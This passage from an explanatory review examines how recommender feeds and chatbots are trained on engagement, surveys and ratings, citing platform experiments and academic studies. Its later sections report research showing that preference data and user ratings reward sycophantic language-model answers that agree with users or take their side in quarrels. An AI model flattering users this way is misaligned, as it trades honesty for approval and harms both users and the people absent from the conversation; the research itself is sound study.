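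The company presented watch time as a measure of satisfaction. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the recommendations, compared it to customers telling a shop how much they liked a camera after buying it. But people also spend time on videos they later regret watching. Goodrow later wrote that he had stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

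YouTube's second change was to ask viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five as "valued watchtime", and it predicts ratings for everyone who doesn't answer. It checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training data. It also weights other signals differently for each person. If someone shares even the videos they rate one or two stars, their shares get little weight.

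Outsiders can't tell how much these ratings affect what people see, because YouTube's account doesn't give their weights. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube has continued to prioritize engagement over people's well-being despite what it says about satisfaction. YouTube's account and Mozilla's criticism could both be true, since a company can add ratings to a formula that engagement still dominates.

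### Tests at Facebook and Meta

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent, according to leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In 2022 Facebook introduced prompts asking people whether they wanted to see more or less of a kind of post. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but as of 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of such a correlation.

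Meta has since published two tests. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users of a large video feed how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and used them to predict whether each person would come back the next day. Adding the answers to a model that already had data on people's behavior raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 percent. Asking whether a video was worth the person's time, or matched their interests, did not significantly improve the predictions.

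Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict the answers and put it into the live ranking. The feed raised a video's score if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76 percent, lowered it if the chance was below 38 percent, and otherwise left it alone. After 14 days, the results compared with the ordinary feed were:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
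| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

(Bakhshi and colleagues label these changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another. Percentages make more sense, since sessions per user isn't a share of anything.)

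The effect on retention is tiny. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it about one extra time a year. One likely reason is that the offline model used people's real answers, while the live feed relied on predictions of them, based largely on behavior. Bakhshi and colleagues found that the answers had little in common with any of the usual engagement signals, which made them informative but also hard to predict. The drop in complaints is larger and more certain, but some drop was to be expected because the model used negative feedback as an input.

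Bakhshi and colleagues, who all work at Meta, are careful about what two weeks can show. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint they referred to "long-term user satisfaction and retention", but in the published version they claim only that the answers help predict whether people return soon.

Meta reported larger effects in the other test. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a ranking based partly on how well people said a video matched their interests. In a test with more than ten million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.8 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta also reports better retention, but its summary gives no figure for retention and no margins of error for any result.

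The same question hadn't helped Bakhshi and colleagues predict who would return. Both results can be right, because a feed built on thousands of such answers may be better for everyone even though one person's answer about one video may do little to predict whether they will open the app tomorrow.

### Inferring value from later behavior

Surveys are sparse, so some researchers have looked for signs of value in what people do later. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the same idea of two selves as Kleinberg and colleagues. They assume that a session can bring a user back either because it was hard to resist or because it was valuable, and that the effect of impulse fades faster. In their model, the rate at which a user returns is:

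rate of return = baseline + sum over past sessions of (p × β₁e^(−β₁t) + u × β₂e^(−β₂t))

Here t is the time since a session, p is the session's impulsive pull and u is its value to the user. The impulsive effect decays at rate β₁ and the effect of value at rate β₂. In the main simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time only 2 percent of the impulsive effect remains, compared with 37 percent of the effect of value. A quick burst of visits after a session therefore probably reflects its impulsive pull, while visits much later probably reflect its value.

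Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data, a platform can recover both pull and value from the timing of visits alone. In their simulations, ranking by estimated value gave users the highest utility possible. Ranking by pull and value together gave users little more than half of that, even when the two conflicted only slightly.

The proof assumes conditions that real feeds don't meet. For example, it assumes that the content of a session doesn't depend on when the user visited before, but a real feed learns from every visit. The method also needs a lot of data. One simulation used about a million sessions from a single user, which would take 280 years at ten sessions a day. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users, but they haven't tested the method on real people.

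Pinterest has tested a simpler approach that uses people's revisits as a training signal. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports better long-term retention in an experiment on 24 million users. Revisits are more common on Pinterest than some other useful signals, such as shares.

Another obstacle is that long-term outcomes take a long time to observe. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to two months later, but waiting two months to identify them would be too late for new shows. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, treat this as a *bandit problem*, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying new ones against repeating what has worked. Their program first estimates each show's 60-day engagement from how listening to older shows developed, then updates the estimate daily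 as new data arrive. To choose a show, it draws a plausible value for each one based on the current estimates and recommends the show with the highest value. Shows with uncertain estimates sometimes draw high values, which gives the program a chance to recommend them and collect more data.

Spotify now uses the method in production, after a live test that Zhang and colleagues say showed a significant benefit. The method solves the problem of delay, but it still maximizes engagement, measured over 60 days instead of one. The longer period would help against podcasts with a misleading title and a dull first episode, but not against a host who keeps people listening for two months by frightening them.

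### When people return out of habit

People may also return to an app because they can't stop. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomized experiment that tested this with American smartphone users. The researchers paid some people to use social media less for a limited time, and these people kept using it less after the payments ended, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit. Others got a tool for limiting their own future screen time and used social media substantially less, although nobody paid them to. People without a self-control problem would have had little use for such limits. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

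The lasting effect of habit is a serious problem for Agarwal and colleagues' method, which treats any lasting effect on visits as a sign of value. If a month of heavy scrolling makes someone scroll more the next month, the method will count the scrolling as good for them. They acknowledge not modeling long-term addiction, and their simulations show that the method can't separate impulse from value when both fade at the same speed. They still expect return visits to be a better guide than clicks on average, and cite evidence that retention and utility are positively correlated. That seems reasonable, since Allcott and colleagues estimate that most use isn't due to poor self-control.

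The survey by Bakhshi and colleagues has a similar weakness, because respondents predict their behavior rather than say whether they approve of it. Someone who wishes they could stop watching videos of street fights might honestly answer that they are "very likely" to return for more.

Low engagement can also be mistaken for dissatisfaction. The dating app Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", so it succeeds when a couple meet on it and never open it again. A ranking trained on return visits would count that outcome as a failure. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Hinge instead asks users how their dates went.

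### Letting users state their values

Users could also tell the feed what they want before it learns anything from their behavior. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested this in two experiments that reordered people's X feeds by Schwartz's values. In one, a questionnaire determined the weight of each value for 141 participants. In the other, 250 participants set the weights with sliders and watched the feed change, then had to distinguish the resulting feed from X's ordinary one without labels.

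Participants could generally recognize the feed that matched their values, but this became harder as they adjusted more values at once, until the difficulty leveled off. This shows that the sliders change the feed in ways people can perceive, but not that people would prefer the new feed after a month or use the sliders at all. Most platforms at the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues reported that only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts.

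Stated values at least aren't inferred from what people find hard to resist, but a feed ranked by them could still be alarming. A system working as intended might show a steady supply of crime reports to someone who puts security first.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* report of March 2025 recommends more user choice and protective defaults for people who never change their settings. It also calls on companies to disclose how their feeds work and to publish audited assessments of their long-term effects. The later commentary recommends holdouts of at least twelve months, which few platforms run. It also rejects the assumption that engagement is a suitable proxy for value, even over the long term. On that view, Spotify's 60-day target and Pinterest's revisits improve on short-term measures but still track engagement rather than value. The institute also points to employees'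 incentives. If a team's bonuses depend on engagement, adding a survey to the ranking formula won't change what the team tries to increase.

### Does the bias disappear or move?

A better objective can reduce hostile material. The clearest evidence comes from a 2022 Facebook test reported by Cunningham and colleagues. Facebook trained a model to predict dislike from simple negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, instead of from surveys. When it added the predictions to its ranking, "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 percent, and survey answers about whether posts were worth people's time improved by 3.3 percent. Although most of the inflammatory content remained, this result and the fall in misinformation in the 2020 test suggest that ranking by engagement had been promoting some material that people didn't want.

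People probably like some of what remains. YouTube acknowledges that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. It says that such videos satisfy only a very small portion of viewers, but a personalized feed can show them to exactly those viewers. YouTube therefore uses a separate classifier, trained on the judgments of human raters, to overrule predicted satisfaction. After it began demoting such "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70 percent less time watching them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. The size of that drop suggests that predicted satisfaction alone had not kept these videos out of recommendations.

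Hostility has the same problem, because people may object to insults aimed at their own side but enjoy those aimed at the other. Ranking by ratings could then remove only the insults aimed at the user's own side, much as the reordering by Milli and colleagues removed mostly tweets from the opposing side.

The result also depends on which question the company asks. Workshop participants had found large differences between the answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible choice, but it meant the survey partly confirmed a judgment the company had already made. A company that wanted to keep its angriest posts could look for a question whose answers favored them.

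## How users and producers adapt

People who tire of clickbait can leave, or they can stay and learn to ignore it. Someone who has clicked on ten headlines that promised a shocking secret and delivered nothing may ignore the eleventh. Defenders of engagement-based ranking can therefore also reply that if people stop clicking on bait, a ranker trained on clicks will stop showing it, even without goodwill or foresight from the company. In the model E = V + bT, experience would push b toward zero. But the people who write the posts can adapt too, which weakens this reply.

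### Learning to ignore ads

The best measurements of this kind of learning come from advertising. Researchers at Google wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads on its search page become less likely to click on ads in general, an effect they call *ads blindness*. This is hard to measure because changing the ads also has an immediate effect on click rates. The immediate effect is often much larger than the learned one, and it varies with the season and other changes to the site.

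Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how they separated the immediate effect of new ads from the learned effect. One group of users sees the new ads every day for months. Another group also sees them, but Google draws this group afresh each day from a large pool of people who otherwise see the ordinary ads. Each day both groups see the new ads under the same conditions, so a difference in their click rates must come from what they saw before. In an invented example, 2.0 percent of ordinary users click on an ad, compared with 1.8 percent of the daily group and 1.7 percent of the long-term group. The immediate effect is a drop of 0.2 percentage points, and the learned effect is a further drop of 0.1.

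*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) tracked how users responded to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. Each time, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The direction depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked on earlier, including the pages behind them, and good ads made users more willing to click. Google responded by giving more weight to users' satisfaction after a click and, over two years, by halving the number of ads on its mobile search page. Hohnhold and colleagues say that this was good for both users and the business.

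LinkedIn used a similar design, with about a million members in each long-term group. Yan and colleagues found that people who saw more ads became less likely to click on them, and people who saw fewer became more likely. They found no measurable learned change in the total number of likes, comments and other interactions with the feed, but they did find one in the number of people who interacted with the feed at all. That change probably came from less active members, some of whom may have learned to respond differently to the feed itself as well as to ads.

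These experiments partly support the reply. People do learn from bad experiences, and Google found it worthwhile to respond. But people can learn to skip ads as a whole category because ads are labeled, and misleading posts have no such label. Google also noticed the effect only because it ran special studies that usually lasted about three months.

### Sceptical readers

Even when people learn to be suspicious, dishonest publishers can adjust. In a simple model by Tom Cunningham, headlines differ in their appeal, s. A true story is worth s to the reader and a false one is worth nothing. Honest publishers run the true headlines they have, while dishonest publishers can invent a headline with any appeal they like. Readers can't tell true headlines from false ones, but they know how often headlines of a given appeal are false, and they click more when they expect more from the story.

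If readers believed everything, every dishonest publisher would choose the most appealing headline possible. Sceptical readers would discount such headlines, so a dishonest publisher would do better with a slightly duller one. The false headlines therefore spread downward until all of them have the same expected payoff for the reader, which Cunningham calls κ (kappa). A headline with appeal below κ isn't worth faking, so all of those are true. Above κ, false headlines fill in until:

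s × (share of headlines that are true) = κ

The share of headlines with appeal s that are true is therefore κ/s. Half of the headlines with an appeal of 2κ are false, as are two thirds of those with an appeal of 3κ.

The value of κ depends on the ratio of dishonest to honest headlines. If the appeal of honest headlines is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there is one dishonest headline for every four honest ones, κ is 0.5. Every headline with an appeal below 0.5 is then true. A third of the headlines above 0.5 are false, as are about half of those with an appeal close to 1.

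Scepticism limits the harm considerably. If readers believed everything, the dishonest headlines would all have the highest level of appeal, where almost nothing would be true, and each would attract as many clicks as a story worth 1. With sceptical readers, each attracts only as many as a story worth 0.5. But scepticism can't remove the negative relation between appeal and truth. If false headlines became rare at some high level of appeal, readers would start to trust headlines at that level again, and producers could gain clicks by lying there.

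Click rates can't separate true headlines from false ones either. Every headline above κ gets the same click rate, so a feed that ranks by clicks puts this mix of true and false headlines ahead of the duller ones, which are all true. To do better, the feed also needs a quality signal.

Real readers are probably worse off than the ones in the model because they often never find out that a story was false, but they are better off in that they can recognize publishers that have misled them before. The model applies only to deception, so it doesn't cover insulting content that gives readers the quarrel they expected.

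### Steering the feed

Users can also adapt by changing how they respond to recommendations. Someone who enjoys a silly song might not press "like" because they don't want the feed to fill with similar songs. To test how common this is, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) and analyzed the behavior of 657 people who used it for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in behavior couldn't come from differences in the recommendations.

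Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group rated 11.7 songs on average and the second group 6.4. Telling people that their likes and dislikes matter more is close to asking them to rate songs, so part of this gap may be obedience. The second group's behavior is better evidence of adaptation because the researchers had not mentioned ratings to them. They still rated about three fewer songs than participants who were told nothing about how the algorithm worked.

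The researchers had also told half the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more ratings than the rest, skipped more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for about 18 percent less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to train the algorithm.

The evidence that participants steered the algorithm was much less clear for listening time than for ratings. People who learned that the algorithm tracked listening time didn't listen significantly longer or shorter on average, and there was only weak evidence that they spent more time on some songs and less on others. If the same holds for feeds, people can easily avoid liking a post they don't want more of, but may find it harder not to pay attention to it. A bias toward threatening material would show up in that attention.

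Around 47 percent of participants described steering the platforms they use in daily life. Some switched to a private browsing mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. The figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and the question included examples of steering. The experiment doesn't show that steering improved anyone's recommendations. It might make them worse, because a platform that treats likes as true preferences will make wrong inferences about people who use them strategically. Recommendations might also get worse because data collected under one algorithm may not predict how people behave under another.

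### Buttons that few people press

Few people use controls such as the "not interested" button, and defaults have a much larger effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, on a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72 percent of people turned the setting on themselves, but 35 percent left it on when it was the default. The other 65 percent turned it off, so people do use controls when they dislike the default enough. Low use may therefore reflect indifference as well as confusing menus. Platforms have tried techniques such as prompting people and making controls easier to find. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold.

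On Facebook in 2022, people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. A feed has to weight such rare signals very heavily for them to matter. Twitter's 2023 weights did this, with one predicted "not interested" canceling 148 predicted likes (74 / 0.5). But if Twitter's users had also pressed "not interested" only once for every 200 likes, the likes on an average post would still have outweighed the dismissals.

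Rare signals can still be valuable when a platform combines them across users. The Facebook model that predicted dislike from such clicks also produced a 4.3 percent increase in a survey measure of whether posts led to useful political discussions. This result covers everyone's feed, so it doesn't show whether a person who presses the button then sees fewer posts of that kind.

Pooling also gives people a way to interfere with other users' feeds. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found some Twitter users reported or dismissed posts to help their own account or a cause. For this reason, some platforms limit how much reports and dismissals count. The risk is greatest for political posts, where a group of partisans could dismiss everything the other side writes, including polite posts.

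### Learning to be outraged

Some adaptation makes a feed more hostile. Arguing with posts they hate may cause the feed to show people more of them. X's former head of product has said that replies had this effect.

People also learn from the reactions to their own posts. Brady and colleagues reported in 2021 that Twitter users who got more likes and shares for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it. The review *Morality in the anthropocene* suggests people might be prone to this because humans evolved to punish wrongdoers in small, interdependent groups. It argues that such instincts are poorly suited to the internet, where feeds and outrageous content can easily exploit them.

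Ranking could strengthen this learning. If a feed shows an angry post to more people, the post gets more likes, and its author has more reason to write another. The whole pool of posts then becomes angrier, and so do the chronological feeds that audits use as a baseline.

The experiments that hid hostile posts had mixed results on whether the process works in reverse. Users of the toxicity extension began to write less toxic posts, though they may just have been imitating what they saw. Nextdoor's users didn't change, although its filter must have removed most of the reactions to their offensive posts. Either the habit outlasts the reward or Nextdoor's users weren't writing for approval. Someone complaining about a parking space, for example, may not care about likes.

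### What creators make

People who post for a living have stronger reasons to adapt. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can put effort into quality, which users like, and into tricks, which users dislike. In the model, tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does. Users skip any post that would leave them worse off than doing something else, and the platform recommends only posts they wouldn't skip.

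A simplified version shows how this works. Two creators compete to be the one whose post the feed shows, which is worth 1 to the winner. Each unit of quality costs a creator 1. The formulas are:

user's benefit = 1 + quality − tricks

engagement = quality + tricks

The 1 in the first formula is what the user gets from a post that took no effort. Solving for the creators' best strategies gives these averages for the post that the user sees:

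| How the feed ranks | Quality | Tricks | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| By engagement, if tricks are free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, if a unit of tricks costs 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

When tricks take no effort, creators add them until the user is only just willing to read the post. Users tolerate more tricks in better posts, so quality and tricks rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this happens in their general model and find the same pattern in the Twitter data from Milli and colleagues. The users in the table protect themselves by refusing any post that would make them worse off. But creators add tricks until these users gain nothing from reading, and the users would be better off with random posts that nobody had worked on.

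Making tricks more expensive lowers quality from 0.67 to 0.14, because tricks are still the cheaper way to win and creators now have to spend money on them that they could have spent on quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this can happen in the general model too. A platform that makes its ranking harder to game might therefore end up with worse posts, unless it also stops rewarding the tricks. The researchers also show that engagement-based ranking can produce less engagement than ranking by quality once creators have responded, so a platform might undermine its own goal. The last row of the table is an ideal, because platforms often can't observe quality directly. The model also assumes that users can tell what a post is worth before they read it, which is least true of clickbait.

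Evidence from real creators is thinner. Cunningham and colleagues report that many publishers say ranking affects them in ways that experiments on individual users don't capture. According to the Wall Street Journal's 2021 account of the documents Frances Haugen copied, Facebook researchers wrote in 2019 that a Polish political party's posts had gone from about half negative to 80 percent negative, and that the party's social media team attributed the shift to the 2018 ranking change.

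This is one team's estimate of its own behavior, and a party accused of negative campaigning has a motive to blame Facebook. Polish politics may also have become more bitter for other reasons. A better test would use Facebook's 2021 decision to stop ranking political posts higher based on predicted comments and shares. If the earlier ranking had made parties more negative, their posts should have become less negative afterward, especially compared with what the same parties published elsewhere.

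## Attention signals and approval signals

If feeds ranked posts by what readers say they want to see, a party would have less reason to attack its rivals for attention, unless readers said they wanted the attacks. Approval has its own biases, and a system trained on ratings can learn them, just as a system trained on clicks learns what people find hard to resist.

### A timeline ranked by stated preference

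Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed using participants' answers from their Twitter audit. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The researchers put each person's ten highest-scoring tweets into a new timeline, breaking ties at random.

Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, the new timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and out-group animosity, fewer partisan tweets, and more happiness. But almost all the partisan tweets that disappeared came from the reader's political opponents, and the attacks that disappeared were on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up about the same share of political tweets in both timelines. The two timelines did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about either side.

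This was a hard test for stated preferences, because the timeline could draw on only about twenty tweets, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected half of them. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome civil tweets from the other side, but such a small pool may have contained few of them.

The scoring was also coarse. Allowing for tweets that appeared in both feeds, the average participant rated about 18 different tweets and wanted to see more tweets like roughly 11 of them. There were usually more approved tweets than places in the feed, so ties were broken at random. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets that didn't express out-group animosity. That greatly reduced the hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side. Because the variant only chooses among tweets with equal scores, it does as well on stated preference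 as the original, though a finer scale might show that some readers preferred the hostile tweets.

### Race and religion

On Facebook, stated preferences had the opposite effect for other kinds of group. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) argues that prejudice affects quick choices more than careful ones, so an algorithm trained on quick choices will learn prejudices that its users don't want.

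They first asked 981 people to choose four movies from a list of recommendations, each with a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while the others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. The hurried participants favored recommendations from their own group by 3.1 percentage points, and the unhurried participants did so by 1.4 points. A ranking program trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, while one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

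A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the theory less well. Their choices showed no significant bias in either condition, and the estimated bias was slightly smaller in the hurried group. Yet the program trained on hurried choices favored own-group recommendations by 3.3 places, compared with 1.9 for the other program. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, which makes a slight bias easier to detect and can also enlarge it in the ranking. This explains why a program can show a bias that is hard to see in the choices, but not why the bias was larger in the program trained on hurried choices.

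For the audit of Facebook, 662 American users shared their screens in video interviews. They rated their friends' posts among the first 60 items in the feed on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7, while interviewers noted the apparent race of each friend. Among posts with equal ratings, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. In India, where the study compared Hindus and Muslims, posts by friends of the user's own religion appeared 1.11 places higher. The ratings showed little or no preference for the user's own group in either country.

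In a smaller American sample, Agan and colleagues compared three sets of ten posts:

| Set of posts | Share from the user's own racial group |
|---|---|
| The ten the user rated highest | 44.7% |
| The first ten in the feed | 50.5% |
| The ten the user had most recently reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

A feed ranked by ratings would therefore have shown these users less of their own group. Part of the gap between the first and last rows comes from the feed, since people can only react to posts it has shown them.

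Agan and colleagues found no detectable racial bias in a second Facebook algorithm, which suggests new friends. They attribute this to people choosing friends more carefully than they scroll, and in a survey of 300 users, people reported deliberating more when adding friends. But Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in other ways. The measurements also differed, because users rated how much they wanted to see each post but only how familiar each suggested friend was.

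### Why politics may be different

Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own party may be a considered preference, while favoring one's own race is more often a reflex. A related reason is that someone who rejects a political tweet from the other party is usually rejecting what it says, whereas a friend's race has nothing to do with the content of most of their holiday photos.

People may also be more willing to admit to one preference than the other. Facebook users gave their ratings in front of an interviewer, and few people would want to reveal a racial preference that way. Agan and colleagues reply that none of the 50 participants they asked had guessed that the study concerned race, and that hiding a preference would have meant keeping a running count across dozens of posts. That makes deliberate concealment unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a habit of rating friends of another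 race a little generously.

Engagement may also have favored different groups on the two sites. Twitter's ranking showed left-leaning users more tweets from the other side, perhaps because people often reply to opponents. On Facebook, the posts came from people users had already accepted as friends, and users reacted mostly to their own group. Ranking by approval would have shown users fewer posts from the group that engagement had favored, at least on Facebook and for left-leaning users on Twitter. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations, because one measured only politics and the other only race and religion.

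### Is a slower reaction a better guide?

If the problem is that people act hastily, a company might not need surveys and could instead give more weight to actions that people think about. Agan and colleagues asked 576 adults about their behavior on several kinds of platform and found that some actions involve much more thought than others. They propose using these differences to estimate what people would choose if they considered every post carefully.

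In a simplified example with invented numbers, surveys rate pausing over a post at 3 on a scale of automaticity and commenting at 1. People pause over posts from their own group 6 percentage points more often than over other posts, and comment on them 3 points more often. The gap between own-group and other posts shrinks by 1.5 points for each step down the scale, so at zero it would be 1.5 points. The platform could treat those 1.5 points as the real preference and the rest as reflex.

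Replies on X fit poorly with the method's assumption that slower actions are closer to what people want. Writing a reply takes more effort than pressing "like", yet in the small sample of Epstein and colleagues, replies were a poorer guide to people's stated values than likes were.

Data on total engagement can't show whether people approved of a post. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden linked posts about political opponents to higher engagement, but warned that they couldn't see who was reacting. A thousand reactions to an insult could come from people who enjoyed it, people who objected to it, or both.

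Asking users whether the feed as a whole suits them may not help much either. Participants in the study by Epstein and colleagues thought X was amplifying values slightly in line with their own (an average correlation of 0.03 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans), but the measured correlations were negative for both parties. A company relying on users' general impressions could miss a mismatch that shows up when people's values are compared with individual posts.

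### What people say should spread

Milli and colleagues cite a survey by Rathje and colleagues in which American adults said that platforms amplify negative, emotional and hostile content but shouldn't. This seems to conflict with the simulated timeline, where attacks on the other side remained. Participants in the two studies were probably answering different questions. People can want less political abuse on a platform and still want to see a particular joke about the other party's leader. If so, a feed trained on what people think should spread might remove more hostility than one trained on what they want to see themselves.

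Neither question deals with falsehoods that people believe. According to Tom Cunningham, users often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". In his experience, answers to most such questions closely track engagement but often conflict with objective measures of quality. Participants in the workshop on non-engagement signals were more optimistic. Milli and colleagues report their consensus that surveys about individual posts typically correlate with platforms' integrity metrics, which track harmful or deceptive content. Part of the difference may come from platforms choosing questions whose answers match their own measures, as Facebook reportedly did.

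No choice of wording fully solves this problem, because a reader who believes a false story thinks they have learned something new and will honestly call it informative.

### Flattery in preference data

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Inversion Problem* that algorithms trained on human behavior often don't predict what their designers want them to predict. A chatbot's reward model predicts which answer people will choose, and the company hopes that answer is the better one.

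Sharma and colleagues carried out an early test of this hope in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They analyzed comparisons from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had picked the more helpful of two answers. They labeled the answers for features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning when the others were equal. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won. Truthfulness also helped, so people were not choosing flattery over truth in general. But a false answer that agreed with the user could make up some of its disadvantage against a true one that didn't.

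Newer work makes the effect look smaller and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyzes three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and takes into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but in many pairs both answers were equally validating. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate and therefore not sycophantic. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who analyzed four datasets and found slightly more flattery in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

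A small margin can still affect a trained system because even a weak bias influences what strict selection picks, as in the bell-curve model. Averages over a whole dataset may also hide the cases where the bias is stronger. Whether an answer agrees with the user probably has little effect on people's preferences when they ask for help with a spreadsheet, and more when they ask who was to blame for a quarrel.

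### How people rate an answer that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that studied quarrels directly, with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves as someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read an answer that either endorsed or criticized that person's behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

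Participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live conversations, the gap was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot 6 to 9 percent more and said they were 13 percent more likely to return to it with similar questions. After these conversations, they were 25 percent more convinced they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

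The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral answers as mild endorsement. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. The distinction matters little for training, since a chatbot that gets a lower score whenever it criticizes users will learn to criticize them less.

The flattering answers were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This resembles the timeline ranked by stated preference, which kept attacks on the other side and dropped attacks on the reader's own side. The comparison is only suggestive, because one study concerned politics and the other concerned private quarrels. But both results fit the idea that approval favors content that takes the user's side, and that some of the resulting harm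 falls on people who don't give the ratings.

It is harder to say whether this counts as exploitation. The test for feeds was whether ranking adds material that goes against what users say they want, but here users say they want the flattery. A fair test would compare users' first rating of the advice with one made after they had heard the other person's account or seen how the conflict ended. Cheng and colleagues collected ratings straight after the answer or conversation, so their results don't show whether people would later regret the advice.

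Combining signals may also work less well for chatbots than for feeds. Surveys can partly correct clicks because people click on posts they don't approve of. Flattery raised both approval and the stated intention to return, so a company that added return visits to its ratings would probably strengthen the bias. (Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back.)

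### Comparison by signal

The table lists the main bias that each signal is likely to reward. Entries marked "inference" go beyond what the studies measured.

| Signal | Bias it rewards | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Curiosity and, for some audiences, a pull toward negative wording | Strong that wording affects clicks, from randomized headline tests. Mixed for negativity, which had no average effect across 398 news platforms. |
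| Dwell time | Difficulty looking away, including from threats (inference) | Weak. The feed audits measured rankings that combine many signals, so they can't isolate this one. |
| Reply | The urge to argue with posts one dislikes | Moderate. Epstein and colleagues had few replies and no causal test, but X's former head of product also blamed predicted replies for ragebait. |
| Return visit | Habit, and possibly an appetite for hostility (inference) | Strong for habit, from a randomized experiment on phone use. Mixed for hostility. |
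| Survey about a post | Preference for one's own political side, and trust in false claims that seem informative | Moderate for politics, from the exploratory timeline of Milli and colleagues. Weak for false claims, which rest on Tom Cunningham's account of platforms' experience. |
| Thumbs-up | Pleasure in being told one is right (inference) | Strong that flattery raises quality ratings, from the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. They didn't measure use of a thumbs-up button. |
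| Pairwise choice | Preference for answers that match one's beliefs | Moderate. The pattern appears in several datasets, but it is correlational, usually small, and partly reflects agreement that was deserved. |

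## Training experiments with language models

Several teams have trained language models on feedback and compared their text before and after, because human ratings alone don't show what a model will write after training on them. Most teams used small models and simulated users, although Chai Research and Meta have run tests with real users.

### How training goes beyond ranking

A company can score a model's responses by users' reactions or with a reward model. The simplest way to use the scores is *best-of-N selection*, in which the system drafts N responses to a message and shows the user the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring responses and discards the rest. *Kahneman-Tversky optimization*, or KTO, makes well-rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. It suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down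 data because it doesn't need two responses to the same message.

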